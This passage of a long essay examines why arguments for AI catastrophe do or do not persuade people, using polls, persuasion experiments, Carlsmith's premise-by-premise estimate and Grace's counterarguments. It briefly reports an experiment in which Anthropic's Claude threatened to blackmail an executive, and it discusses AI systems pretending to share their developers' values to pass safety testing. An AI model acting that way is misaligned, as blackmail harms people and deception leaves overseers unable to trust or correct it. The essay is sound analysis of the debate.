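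Advocates often blame how the argument is presented. In *Meta on the simplest case for AI catastrophe*, Linch (2026) complains that the usual introductions rely on insider jargon, stop to explain how the writer disagrees with other writers, and sound like science fiction, though they no longer need to in 2026. This may well be right, and it would help explain why the technical argument fails to persuade people. But Dynomight's version, which has no jargon, still drew dozens of objections on Hacker News.

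Several of the objectors accepted that AI might become very intelligent, but not that it would have interests of its own. One thought a better comparison would be robots with an IQ of 300 that obey whoever made them, so that "the humans that control them" are the real risk. Another said that the aliens would all be working for some government or terrorist group. A reader who sided with Dynomight replied that a clever but subservient AI serving Dr Evil was a different problem, and that the argument was about an AI with its own motivations. The objectors understood that great intelligence can be dangerous, but they expected the danger to come from the people using it.

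Many Americans seem to see it the same way. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two per cent chose humans and 33 per cent chose the agents, while 2 per cent volunteered that there would be no harm and 12 per cent gave no opinion. The poll followed a run of warnings about rogue AI agents, which if anything should have led more people to choose the agents.

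The majority may still have understood the danger of autonomous agents. People had to choose, and someone very worried about both might pick humans because scams and deepfakes are already here. A third of the public is also a lot for an idea that was recently confined to science fiction and a few research groups. Of those who chose one of the two dangers, about 39 per cent chose the agents. The result does count against a stronger version of Herd's claim, that misaligned AI is the first danger people think of when they consider powerful AI, because most seem to think first of what other people will do with it.

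### What briefing legislators can show

Legislators look like a good test of whether nontechnical people can follow the argument, because few of them have a background in machine learning and campaigners such as ControlAI try to win them over. In December 2025, the *Guardian* reported that scores of British parliamentarians had joined a call to regulate the most powerful AI systems (linked from the front page of ControlAI's website, *Superintelligent AI*). *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that by September 2026, legislators in Britain and the United States had introduced bills to ban superintelligent AI.

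At least some busy people with no special training can follow the argument and are willing to support it publicly. It is much harder to say how many would, because the legislators who agree to a meeting about AI risk are not a random sample.

Suppose campaigners write to all 650 members of the House of Commons. A hundred agree to meet them, and forty of those sign a statement. The campaigners could truthfully report that 40 per cent of the MPs they briefed had signed, but those forty are only 6 per cent of the House, and if thirty of them were already worried before the meeting, the briefings changed at most ten minds. To learn more, the campaigners would have to survey MPs before and after each meeting and invite them in random order, so that they could compare the MPs invited first with those still waiting. Even then, signing a statement carries little risk for an MP, so a vote against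 the party's wishes would be better evidence.

A briefing also contains more than the simple argument. ControlAI's front page leads with the headline that top experts say AI poses an extinction risk on a par with nuclear war, rather than with chimpanzees or aliens. An MP who signs after hearing this may be deferring to the experts without having thought about whether a more capable agent would be dangerous. That might be sensible, but it doesn't show that the argument is easy to grasp.

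Something similar happened in Washington in September 2026. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) traces the alarm to warnings from Anthropic insiders that AI could end humanity. At about the same time, Senator Bernie Sanders was organising a private bipartisan briefing for 16 September. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the planned speakers as Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Members of Congress could have heard the simple argument at any time in the previous decade, but the people making it that month were new, and there had been an incident to investigate.

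### Does the argument smuggle in human drives?

If people find the argument easy to grasp because they have experience of dangerous people, they may be attributing human motives to software. One Hacker News commenter objected to Dynomight's alien analogy on similar grounds, saying that readers associate alien invasions with mass slaughter and carry that association over to AI, even though AI, unlike aliens, is built by humans.

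Even careful scientists imagine aliens this way. Klaes (2010) recounts Stephen Hawking's view that life that evolved elsewhere as it did here would probably be territorial and predatory, like most creatures on Earth. Hawking had a reason to expect this, because natural selection would have shaped the aliens too. It has not shaped AI in the same way, so a reader who imagines AI as being like these aliens needs a different reason to expect aggression.

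*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in the magazine *Noema* by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, gives the fullest version of this objection. They deny that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. Humans have driven other species extinct, but they know of no other species that has done this to a less intelligent one. There are cases of the reverse. In the Late Devonian, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably contributed to a mass extinction that killed three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably brighter than plants. Richards and colleagues think natural selection very often leads to cooperation between species, and that people picture evolution as a struggle for dominance partly because we are primates.

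Richards and colleagues then list the ways one species can cause another's extinction: competing with it for resources, hunting or over-consuming it, and changing its environment. They argue that none applies to AI as it stands. Humans supply AI's electricity and chips, so a superintelligent AI would presumably want to keep us alive, much as we have reason to preserve the plants that produce our oxygen. That would change only if machines took over mining, shipping, power plants and chip factories, and people would have many chances to intervene before that happened.

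The essay seriously weakens the usual "second species" argument. Intelligence alone does not decide which species survives, and anyone who relies on the comparison with chimpanzees has to explain why AI would resemble humans more than other clever animals. But the essay's example of Devonian plants is awkward for its own case. The plants had no drive to dominate, yet their growth changed the atmosphere and killed other species. If a species can cause a mass extinction without hostility or even a brain, an AI would not need human drives to be dangerous.

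Defenders of the simple argument also reply that it requires only that the AI be more capable than we are and have different goals. When the commenter who disliked the aliens objected to their violent associations, another answered that the aliens might well be benign, and asked "Would you stake the entirety of humankind on that 'might'?" Denise's regional manager can be a danger to her just by wanting lower costs and being better at getting them, without hating her or wanting to dominate her.

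The dependence argument also proves less than its proponents want. They concede that an AI in a fully automated economy might decide that humans are superfluous. So they agree with the people they criticise about what could eventually happen, but disagree about how long automation would take and whether anyone would stop it in time. Their confidence that automation will be slow rests partly on robotics, which in 2023 they did not expect to advance at anything like the pace of AI. That forecast is a reasonable basis for not worrying yet, but it has little to do with whether people are projecting human drives onto machines.

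A more damaging form of the charge concerns goals. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who run the AI company Mechanize, complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that writers who expect AI to have an alien mind offer extended metaphors instead of evidence. The reply that the argument needs only capability and different goals does not answer this complaint, because the metaphor supplies the goals. Any alien that has crossed interstellar space obviously wants something, so a listener never has to ask whether the thirty aliens have plans of their own. Whether a trained program will have its own plans is one of the main things experts dispute.

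*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) begins its outline of the case for AI danger with the claim that any given superhuman AI system is likely to be goal-directed, and lists three reasons people give for believing it. Goal-directed behaviour is useful, so companies will pay for it. Training may produce systems with goals even when nobody intends it to. According to coherence arguments, a system that is somewhat goal-directed may also become more so over time, because inconsistent preferences lead it to waste resources by its own standards.

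The first reason is easy to explain to anyone who would rather have an AI that books the whole holiday than one that lists some hotels. But it only shows that companies will build systems that pursue the goals they are given, which the commenters who imagined obedient robots already believed. The second reason explains why an AI might end up with goals that nobody gave it, but it is much harder to explain to someone who has only a few minutes to listen.

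## How far arguments change what people believe

Even a listener with time to study the technical argument might find it hard to accept, because its conclusion depends on several claims all being true. Carlsmith assigned a probability to each of six premises and multiplied them, which makes it easy to see where listeners might disagree.

### Multiplying six premises

The figures date from April 2021. Each one assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

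| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith's probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand power | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that avoid unintended power-seeking are much harder to build than ones that don't but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
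| The problem grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

When Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10 per cent in May 2022, the six figures stayed as they were.

Almost every step of the argument requires a different kind of judgement. The listener has to forecast whether the technology to build such systems will exist. Whether people will want to build them is partly a business question, and Carlsmith's main doubt is that collections of specialised tools might do the same work without any system that makes its own plans. Judging how hard it is to build safe systems takes some engineering knowledge. Carlsmith found this especially difficult to estimate, partly because ordinary testing should reveal many problems unless a system is actively pretending to be safe. To decide whether a trillion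 dollars of damage is likely, the listener has to predict how companies and governments will respond to warning shots, smaller incidents that people take as a sign of much worse to come. Then the listener has to assume that the damage, equal to about six Hurricane Katrinas, has already happened, and guess whether the world would respond effectively.

It is easy to forget that each premise assumes the earlier ones are true. Suppose Denise accepts Carlsmith's figures for the first three premises, which takes her to 21 per cent. When she hears about the trillion dollars of damage, she thinks of today's chatbots and says 10 per cent. She says 10 per cent again when asked whether humanity would lose power for good. Her total is now 0.2 per cent, about 26 times lower than Carlsmith's. But she was supposed to picture a world in which dangerous systems are much easier to build than safe ones and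 people badly want to build them. If she had, she might have agreed with Carlsmith. Carlsmith warns about this mistake, which makes the premises look more independent than they are.

Strong doubt about one premise is enough to make the conclusion very unlikely. A listener who agrees with Carlsmith about everything else but puts the premise about safe systems at 5 per cent instead of 40 gets a total of 0.6 per cent. An advocate can't raise the total by nearly as large a factor by removing doubt about one premise. Completely persuading someone of a premise they had put at 40 per cent multiplies the total by 2.5, which takes Carlsmith's 5 per cent to about 13. Completely persuading them of both the 40 per cent premises takes it to 32 per cent. By 2026 a listener might reasonably treat the first premise as almost settled, but that only raises the total to 8 per cent.

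Some people who worry about AI think that splitting up the question like this makes the danger look too small. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* complains that Carlsmith asks whether we will avoid a catastrophe, when he should ask whether we will reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. Eli compares this to the concern of Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that it may be more natural to list the ways things could fail than the steps that must all happen for a catastrophe to occur. If a catastrophe requires six premises to be true, and each is 80 per cent likely, the risk is 26 per cent. But if preventing one requires six things to go right, and each has an 80 per cent chance of doing so, the risk is 74 per cent. Which calculation is appropriate depends on whether humanity would survive a single failure, and that is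 a large part of what people disagree about.

Carlsmith anticipated some of this. Carlsmith grants that AI could cause a catastrophe without all six premises being true, and suggests adding a percentage point or two to account for that. The report also includes a three-premise version, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which again comes to about 5 per cent, although Carlsmith admits to being used to thinking in terms of the original six. The total ranged from about 1 per cent with optimistic figures for the premises to about 40 per cent with pessimistic ones. Carlsmith's own central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent, depending partly on mood. A listener who finishes the argument without a firm number is therefore in much the same position as Carlsmith.

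### Ten arguments and one about music

In 2024 AI Impacts tested ten arguments for AI risk on the American public. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes the four polls, which had about 570 participants in total, 500 of them in the main one. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity go extinct or lose most of its power. They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their estimate again. Some read a fake argument, which had the same introduction as the others but claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

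In the main poll, 20 per cent of people raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it and 65 per cent did not change it. The real arguments raised the average estimate by about 1.3 percentage points. If people had been equally likely to move up or down, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in fifteen.

The music argument ranked third worst at raising participants' estimates but third best on how compelling they found it. The average rating for every argument was between 2 and 3. AI Impacts took these results as evidence against the idea that the public can tell an argument from random noise. Some participants may have meant by their ratings only that they agreed AI would change music, but many other answers were just as puzzling. One person, for example, rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26 per cent to zero.

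In the first round, AI Impacts presented each argument with a list of counterarguments. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimate, seven raised it and 12 did not change it. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose slightly overall. The first round's sample was tiny, but its format was closer to real life, where listeners usually hear or think of a reply, as Hagens did within seconds when talking to Leahy. A reader of the results suggested adding an answer to each counterargument, which might cancel out the effect of merely knowing that counterarguments exist.

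The arguments that raised estimates most were about human processes getting out of control. In one, people who gain much more power through AI may choose a future that everyone else would consider catastrophic. In another, AI will speed up the development of other dangerous technologies and make them available to more people. In a third, events will move too fast for people to control. The "second species" argument, which is close to Herd's simple one, was less effective. This fits the Quinnipiac poll, in which more people feared humans using AI than AI agents acting on their own.

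AI Impacts also tested a more technical argument, about highly competent agents whose goals are incompatible with human welfare, and it ended up in the same group as the simpler "second species" argument. This is the closest any of the experiments on belief comes to comparing the simple argument with the technical one, and it gives little reason to think the simple one works much better. But with 500 people and eleven arguments, only about 45 people read each one, so the poll could easily have missed a real difference.

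The argument from expert opinion did worst, which is surprising because campaigners rely on it so much. In the version AI Impacts published, typical members of several expert groups put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at between 0.4 and 5 per cent. A reader pointed out that participants began with much higher estimates, averaging 24 per cent, so they may have moved towards the experts' figure. If so, the argument did persuade them, but it lowered their estimates because the experts were less pessimistic than they were. ControlAI's headline might not have this effect, because it compares AI with nuclear war and doesn't mention a percentage.

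### An evening at Harvard

People had much longer to think about the argument at a public book event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned Soares for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments collected from colleagues and people in AI safety. Kestin asked, among other things, whether language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

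*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) covers an event attended by about 180 people, 89 of whom completed surveys both before and after it. Respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability of extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies could carry on largely unimpeded. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and how much people's estimates changed depended on how much they already knew.

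| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Unchanged | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 |

The people who knew little about the subject moved most, and none of them moved down. This is some of the best evidence for Herd's view that people will respond once they engage, but you would also expect it if the better informed had already heard the arguments.

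Before the event, people's estimates had no significant relationship with how much they had read about the subject. Afterwards, the least familiar people tended to give the highest estimates. If learning about the danger gradually led people to a settled view, newcomers should have moved towards the estimates of people who knew more, but they moved past them. The arguments may be most alarming when they are new, or, as the study suggests, the experts may have been better at judging Kestin's counterarguments.

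It is unclear how much of the change the arguments caused, because the study had no control group, such as people who spent an hour at a different lecture and then answered the same questions. Some participants may have felt they ought to look persuaded after listening to Soares, although the survey was anonymous. The ranges were also wide. Moving one range in the middle counted as 20 points, so two experts out of ten each moving down one range would produce the experts' average fall of 4 points.

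The audience was also unusual. They had chosen to spend an evening on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93 per cent of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Denise would probably not have been there, so we don't know whether she would have moved by 12 points.

### Experiments with a comparison group

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by assigning readings at random. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a study that did this with AI experts, most of them academic researchers. Some read a passage by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the dangers of misaligned AI, some read Bill Joy's older warning about technology, and some read a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The rest read a *Wired* article about AI that did not mention extinction. Before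 and after reading, all the experts said how much they agreed with nine statements, such as that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly.

The readers became very slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the different texts had similar effects. Of the 111 experts who took part, only 87 continued past the reading. That left about 22 people per text, enough to detect only a large effect. The experiment suggests that a short reading is unlikely to convert many machine-learning researchers, but it can't rule out a shift as small as the one AI Impacts saw.

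Much larger experiments have found a clear effect on the general public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three, run in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity, another read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

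People who read the extinction headlines rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe than the control group did. On a five-point scale, the difference was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, about what you would get if one person in four moved up a point and nobody else moved. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the effect was weaker and not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Headlines mostly assert a danger without arguing for it, so these readers may have become more worried because the claim came from a newspaper-like source, not because they had considered an argument.

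#### Whether extinction warnings distract people

Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether such warnings draw attention away from harms AI is already doing, such as bias and misinformation, as critics often complain. They found no consistent sign that reading about extinction made people less concerned about those harms. In the second experiment, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result on the edge of statistical significance. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

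*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical review, reached a similar conclusion about public debate. It found little support for the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, because attention to those harms had not decreased and had in some cases grown alongside such talk. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against a simple version of the complaint, but points out that they leave open whether extinction warnings distort funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Survey participants do not decide what governments fund, and they do not have to choose between dangers the way an official with only one AI team to assign does.

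#### Whether human-like language matters

The previous section suggested that people may accept the simple argument because they imagine AI as a person. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*. They gave Americans neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems, worded to make AI sound more or less human. Where one version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think", the other referred to the mechanisms behind them. The wording made almost no difference to what people thought about safety testing, job losses or AI's effect on society.

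A separate group of 97 people read what the researchers called the Doomsday packet. It contained extracts from a report on catastrophic AI risks, a news story about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's account of an experiment in which its model Claude threatened to blackmail an executive. Afterwards, the group had a clearly worse view of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. The results on losing control of AI were inconclusive.

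Only the first of those results is easy to interpret, because it is the only one for which people answered the same question before and after reading. On safety testing, they first said whether testing could eliminate flaws and prevent hacking, and afterwards whether it could prevent misuse and false statements. They might have given less confident answers to the second set whatever they had read. On losing control, they first said whether they agreed that AI can influence opinions, which is hard to deny, and afterwards whether humans might become unable to turn off advanced AI, which is a much stronger claim. If their average agreement stayed about the same, they may well have become more worried.

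The experiment and Hoes and Gilardi's results together suggest that what people read about AI matters more than whether the writer makes AI sound human. This is weak evidence against the suspicion that the simple argument works only because of human-like language. We can learn less from the experiment about Dynomight's aliens, because none of the participants read about beings with plans of their own.

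### Concrete stories and lasting effects

Herd complained about abstract arguments, so perhaps people would respond more to something concrete. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two other distant risks, cuts to science funding and a cyberattack on satellites. An AI system asked participants about their lives and helped each write a story in which the event affected them. In a science-funding story, for example, the participant had to wait 14 months to see a specialist because cuts had left fewer doctors in training. Other participants read an expert's story on the same subject, or used the system to write about something irrelevant, like meeting a celebrity.

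The personal stories made both risks feel closer than the expert's story did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). But making a risk feel closer did not reliably change what people wanted done. Support for action on satellite security rose by 0.54 standard deviations, while support for science funding rose by only 0.16. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected the larger effect for satellites because the subject is less politically divisive.

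In the science-funding study, nearly all of the change in attitudes came from people who knew little about the subject. The pattern at Harvard was similar, but this study had a comparison group. If the same holds for AI danger, personal stories would most affect newcomers while AI is still less divisive, and would work less well as people take political sides. But nobody has yet tried this with AI danger, and a 14-month wait for a doctor is easier to picture than humanity losing control of its future.

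Almost all the results so far come from asking people what they think immediately after they have read or heard something. A field experiment on universal basic income suggests treating such results with caution. For eight weeks, an AI assistant covertly tried to change people's minds about the policy. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports that this would have changed a hypothetical vote by about one percentage point, which could be chance. When other participants had a single open conversation with an AI as part of a survey, their views moved by about half a point on a five-point scale, ten times as much as in the field. Apart from how long the persuasion lasted, the groups differed because only the second was in a survey and knew that the subject was under discussion. Both are also true of people who read arguments about AI danger in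 an experiment, so the effect on someone who comes across the same arguments in ordinary life could be much smaller.

### Whether the public is right to be unpersuaded

Many sceptics have a simpler explanation, that the danger is speculative and people are sensible not to believe in it without evidence. The article *Big bang, low bar* argues against this view. It quotes the editors of *Nature*, who want people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and a *Washington Post* piece that called the danger "a purely hypothetical risk". Some experts in Field's experiment made the same complaint about the passages they read.

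People can doubt the argument for AI danger without thinking AI is harmless. Grace, who runs surveys and writes about AI risk, has listed gaps in the basic argument, many of them about quantities nobody has measured. AI systems may well be goal-directed to some degree, but a household robot could keep a house tidy by following thousands of simple rules, without looking for cleverer ways to make the world tidier. Companies want useful agents, but they also have reasons to avoid systems that pursue goals so relentlessly that they cause expensive side effects. We would need to know how strong these pressures are, and how goal-directed a system has to be before it is a threat.

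Grace has similar doubts about values. People already want different things, and this is not usually catastrophic, so an AI's values would only have to be close enough to ours. Some writers argue that human values are fragile, because leaving out a single one, such as our dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Grace replies that a human face without a nose would also look terrible, yet AI systems that learn from photographs hardly ever leave out the nose, as a child drawing from memory might. Grace does see one serious exception. A system that understands its situation might only pretend to share its developers' values, and its real goals could then be almost anything.

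One of Grace's 2022 scenarios for how things might turn out well was that customers would mostly want systems that turn one thing into another, such as a description into a picture, and companies would easily avoid other kinds. Developers have since put much effort into agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, so that scenario looks less likely. How close an AI's values need to be to ours is still an open question.

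Carlsmith also gives reasons for doubt that don't depend on any particular premise. The story feels like "a very specific way things could go", and detailed visions of the future are usually wrong. Most of the people Carlsmith discusses the subject with are friends and colleagues who were drawn to it because they were already worried. So a sensible person could follow the technical argument to the end and still put the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent, which may be worth worrying about but is no reason to expect disaster.

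It is much less clear that this explains what the public thinks. People who reject the danger as speculative should give it a low probability, but the average estimate in AI Impacts' polls was 24 per cent before anyone had read an argument. People who reject weak arguments should also recognise one, but participants found the claim about music as compelling as most of the real arguments. Two of the other results fit the sceptics' explanation better. People lowered their estimates when they saw counterarguments, and Hoes and Gilardi's participants thought that present harms, for which there is plenty of evidence, were more likely than a catastrophe. Even if the sceptics are right about the argument, few of the people in these studies seem to have considered it and rejected it for the sceptics' reasons.

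### What a small shift means

People who already put the risk at 24 per cent still have plenty of room to raise their estimate. Changes from different starting points are easier to compare using odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An argument that doubles the odds takes someone from 1 per cent to 2, from 24 per cent to 39, or from 50 per cent to 67. The average change in AI Impacts' main poll was roughly equivalent to multiplying the odds by 1.07, and the average change at Harvard to multiplying them by 1.3. These figures are rough because averages don't show how much each person's estimate changed, but the change in the AI Impacts poll was small.

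A better explanation is that many people already thought the danger was at least as likely as the argument says. The median answer in AI Impacts' polls was 11 per cent, close to Carlsmith's revised estimate, and the mean was more than twice as high. Someone who started at 24 per cent and accepted all of Carlsmith's original figures would have to lower their estimate to 5 per cent. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Kestin and Soares cite, the median answer to a similar question was also 5 per cent, while their own audience said about 50 per cent before Soares spoke. If "unmoved" means that hearing the argument does not raise a person's estimate, some unmoved people are more pessimistic than those who make the argument.

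People may not believe the numbers they give. Participants gave much lower estimates when they chose a range by pressing a button than when they used a slider or typed a figure, perhaps because buttons for "less than 1 per cent" and "1 to 5 per cent" made a small answer seem acceptable. The reader who explained the effect of expert opinion also suspected that people say a higher number than they believe, since the world would look different if the typical person expected a one-in-nine chance of extinction. That isn't conclusive, because people can believe in a danger and do nothing about it. But someone who has never thought about the question has to come up with a number on the spot, and may give a different one a few minutes later without having changed their mind.

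An argument could make people more confident in their p(doom) without changing the number. After Soares and Kestin's talk at Harvard, the share who were very or completely confident in their estimate rose from 17 to 28 per cent, with the largest rise in confidence among those who had known little about the subject. Kestin and Soares report that confidence also rose among people whose estimates stayed the same. Someone who said 50 per cent before the talk because they had no idea, and 50 per cent afterwards because they had weighed the arguments, would count as unmoved if only p(doom) were measured.

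## Whether worry about AI turns into action

People can become surer that AI is dangerous, and more worried about it, without doing anything differently. This is partly because worrying requires no sacrifice. Denise can be very concerned about AI, grocery prices, her health insurance and the war with Iran all at once, but she has to choose one when asked to name the most important problem. She may not choose AI, even if she is as worried about it as she says.

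AI also has some disadvantages as a political issue. Denise buys groceries every week, but nobody can tell her whether or when AI might escape human control. She probably also has a view on which party would do more about prices, but few Americans in the AP and NORC poll of October 2026 thought either party had an advantage in handling AI, as Fortune reported. Voters who see no difference between the parties on AI can't do much about it by choosing between them.

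Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that AI's low priority among voters matters for policy, because lobbyists and officials tend to settle the questions that voters don't rank highly. Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public over AI risks. They want public pressure for regulation but think warning people about extinction is a poor way to create it.

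### Where AI comes when people have to choose

In June 2025, Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Without prompting, people ranked AI as less important than war, unemployment, climate change and mental health. Yet in various polls cited by Trippenbach and colleagues, around 60 per cent of people were concerned about losing control of AI.

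The events of summer 2026 don't seem to have moved AI up Americans' list of national problems. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. In its *Most Important Problem* results, the category "advancement of computers/technology" stood at 1 per cent in August, September and October 2026. In October, 26 per cent named the government and 17 per cent the cost of living. The technology category is only a rough guide, because Gallup has no separate category for AI. It might include someone angry about social media and leave out someone who fears losing a job to AI but answers "unemployment". Still, it stood at 1 per cent in the same month that 73 per cent of adults told Quinnipiac they were concerned about AI threatening human survival.

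Issues other than AI also lead when pollsters ask about voting. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) lists the economy, healthcare and the Iran war as voters' top priorities in late October. On election day, about four in ten voters told the Associated Press that the economy was the most important issue, and about three in ten said the state of democracy (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026).

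People who work in politics had expected this. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), senior congressional staff predicted in the spring which issues would matter most to voters. In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, Mills (2026) covers a public discussion after the election at which Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, described the firm's findings. The exit polls in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) seem to suggest the opposite.

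| When (2026) | Who answered | What they had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Senior congressional staff (Punchbowl News) | Pick the three issues that would matter most to voters | 6% picked AI or data centres, 93% the cost of living |
| May–June | Registered voters (*The Argument*) | Pick their own top two issues | 6% picked AI |
| October | Adults (Gallup) | Name the country's most important problem, with no list | 1% named computers or technology |
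| November | Voters (Cygnal) | Say what drove their vote | 1% said AI |
| November | Voters (CBS News exit polls) | Say how much data centres mattered to their vote | More than half called them a major factor |

Cygnal's 1 per cent and CBS's majority can both be right, because a voter can name several major factors but only one main reason. CBS also reports that data centres were not the most important issue. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) calls them "a top issue" for a majority, which is fair only if a voter can have several top issues. The two pollsters also asked about different things, and someone who dislikes a data centre planned nearby may not think of that as a view about AI.

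### Three psychological barriers

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that three features of human psychology explain why people who fear extinction rank it so low. The evidence for these features comes from experiments on bail, pollution and lists of adjectives. The researchers admit that applying them to AI is "inferential", since they know of no experiment that has tested them on warnings about AI.

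#### Avoiding thoughts of death

According to terror management theory, which American psychologists developed in the 1980s, knowing that we will die causes deep anxiety. We cope by pushing the thought away and by holding on to beliefs that make life seem orderly and worthwhile. A reminder of death should therefore make people cling harder to what they already believe. If so, a slogan like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" would catch people's attention and then make them dismiss it.

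In an experiment published in 1989, Abram Rosenblatt and colleagues asked 22 judges in Tucson, Arizona, to set bail for a woman accused of prostitution in a made-up case. The half who first wrote about their own death set bail at $455 on average, and the others set it at $50. The researchers concluded that thinking about death had made the judges keener to punish someone who offended their moral views.

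Hundreds of experiments seemed to support the theory, and a 2010 review of 277 of them found a sizeable average effect. But a large replication project called Many Labs 4 cast doubt on it. Researchers in 17 laboratories, with 1,550 participants, repeated a well-known 1994 experiment in which Americans who had thought about death showed a stronger preference for a writer who praised the United States over one who criticised it. In the replication, thinking about death made no detectable difference, even in the laboratories that followed advice from the original researchers. Defenders of the theory replied that the project had departed from its own plan and that the effect reappears when laboratories with too few participants are left out. The theory may still be right, but it is weak grounds for telling campaigners what not to say.

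It also fits poorly with how people respond to other threats. Two-thirds of Americans told YouGov in 2023 that they were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, and they didn't seem to recoil from the question. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves say that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about a nuclear attack on the United States, succeeded in raising concern about nuclear weapons. They explain this exception by saying that nuclear war was not remote from people's experience, because they had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. That may explain why the film felt real, but not why audiences were willing to think about death, which those memories should have made harder.

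Campaigners sometimes take this idea too far. *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, an essay by the campaign group PauseAI, which wants a pause in AI development, argues that people call AI safety a cult or a conspiracy because the truth is too frightening to accept. That is probably true of some people. But if doubt is treated as a symptom of fear, it can never count as evidence against the argument. Herd's diagnosis has the same problem.

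#### Underestimating things that double

People tend to underestimate exponential growth. In a 1975 experiment, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an imaginary pollution index that had risen from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years, and asked them to guess its value five years later. If the pattern continued, the value would be about 22,000. In tasks like this, it was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give less than a tenth of the right figure. Telling them about exponential growth beforehand didn't help.

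Suppose that the longest job an AI system can do on its own would take a person one hour, and that this length doubles every six months. After a year, the system can do a four-hour job. Denise sees the three-hour increase and expects the same each year, which would make 16 hours after five years. But the length doubles ten times in five years, so the real figure is 1,024 hours, or about half a year of full-time work, which is 64 times her forecast. Three-quarters of the five-year increase comes in the last year, when the figure rises from 256 hours to 1,024.

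This bias is much better established than the effect of thinking about death, and there is some evidence that it affects political opinions. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Joris Lammers and colleagues found that Americans underestimated how fast infections were growing, and that correcting this error increased support for social distancing. Someone who makes Denise's mistake about AI could easily conclude that governments have decades to prepare.

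It is less clear that the bias explains the public's attitude to AI, because people can feel that things are moving quickly without being able to calculate exponential growth. People who underestimate the growth of AI should think it is developing slowly, but 64 per cent of Americans told AP and NORC that it is developing too fast. They should also find talk of runaway change unconvincing, but the claim that events will move too fast for people to control was one of the more effective arguments in AI Impacts' polls.

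#### No connection to one's own life

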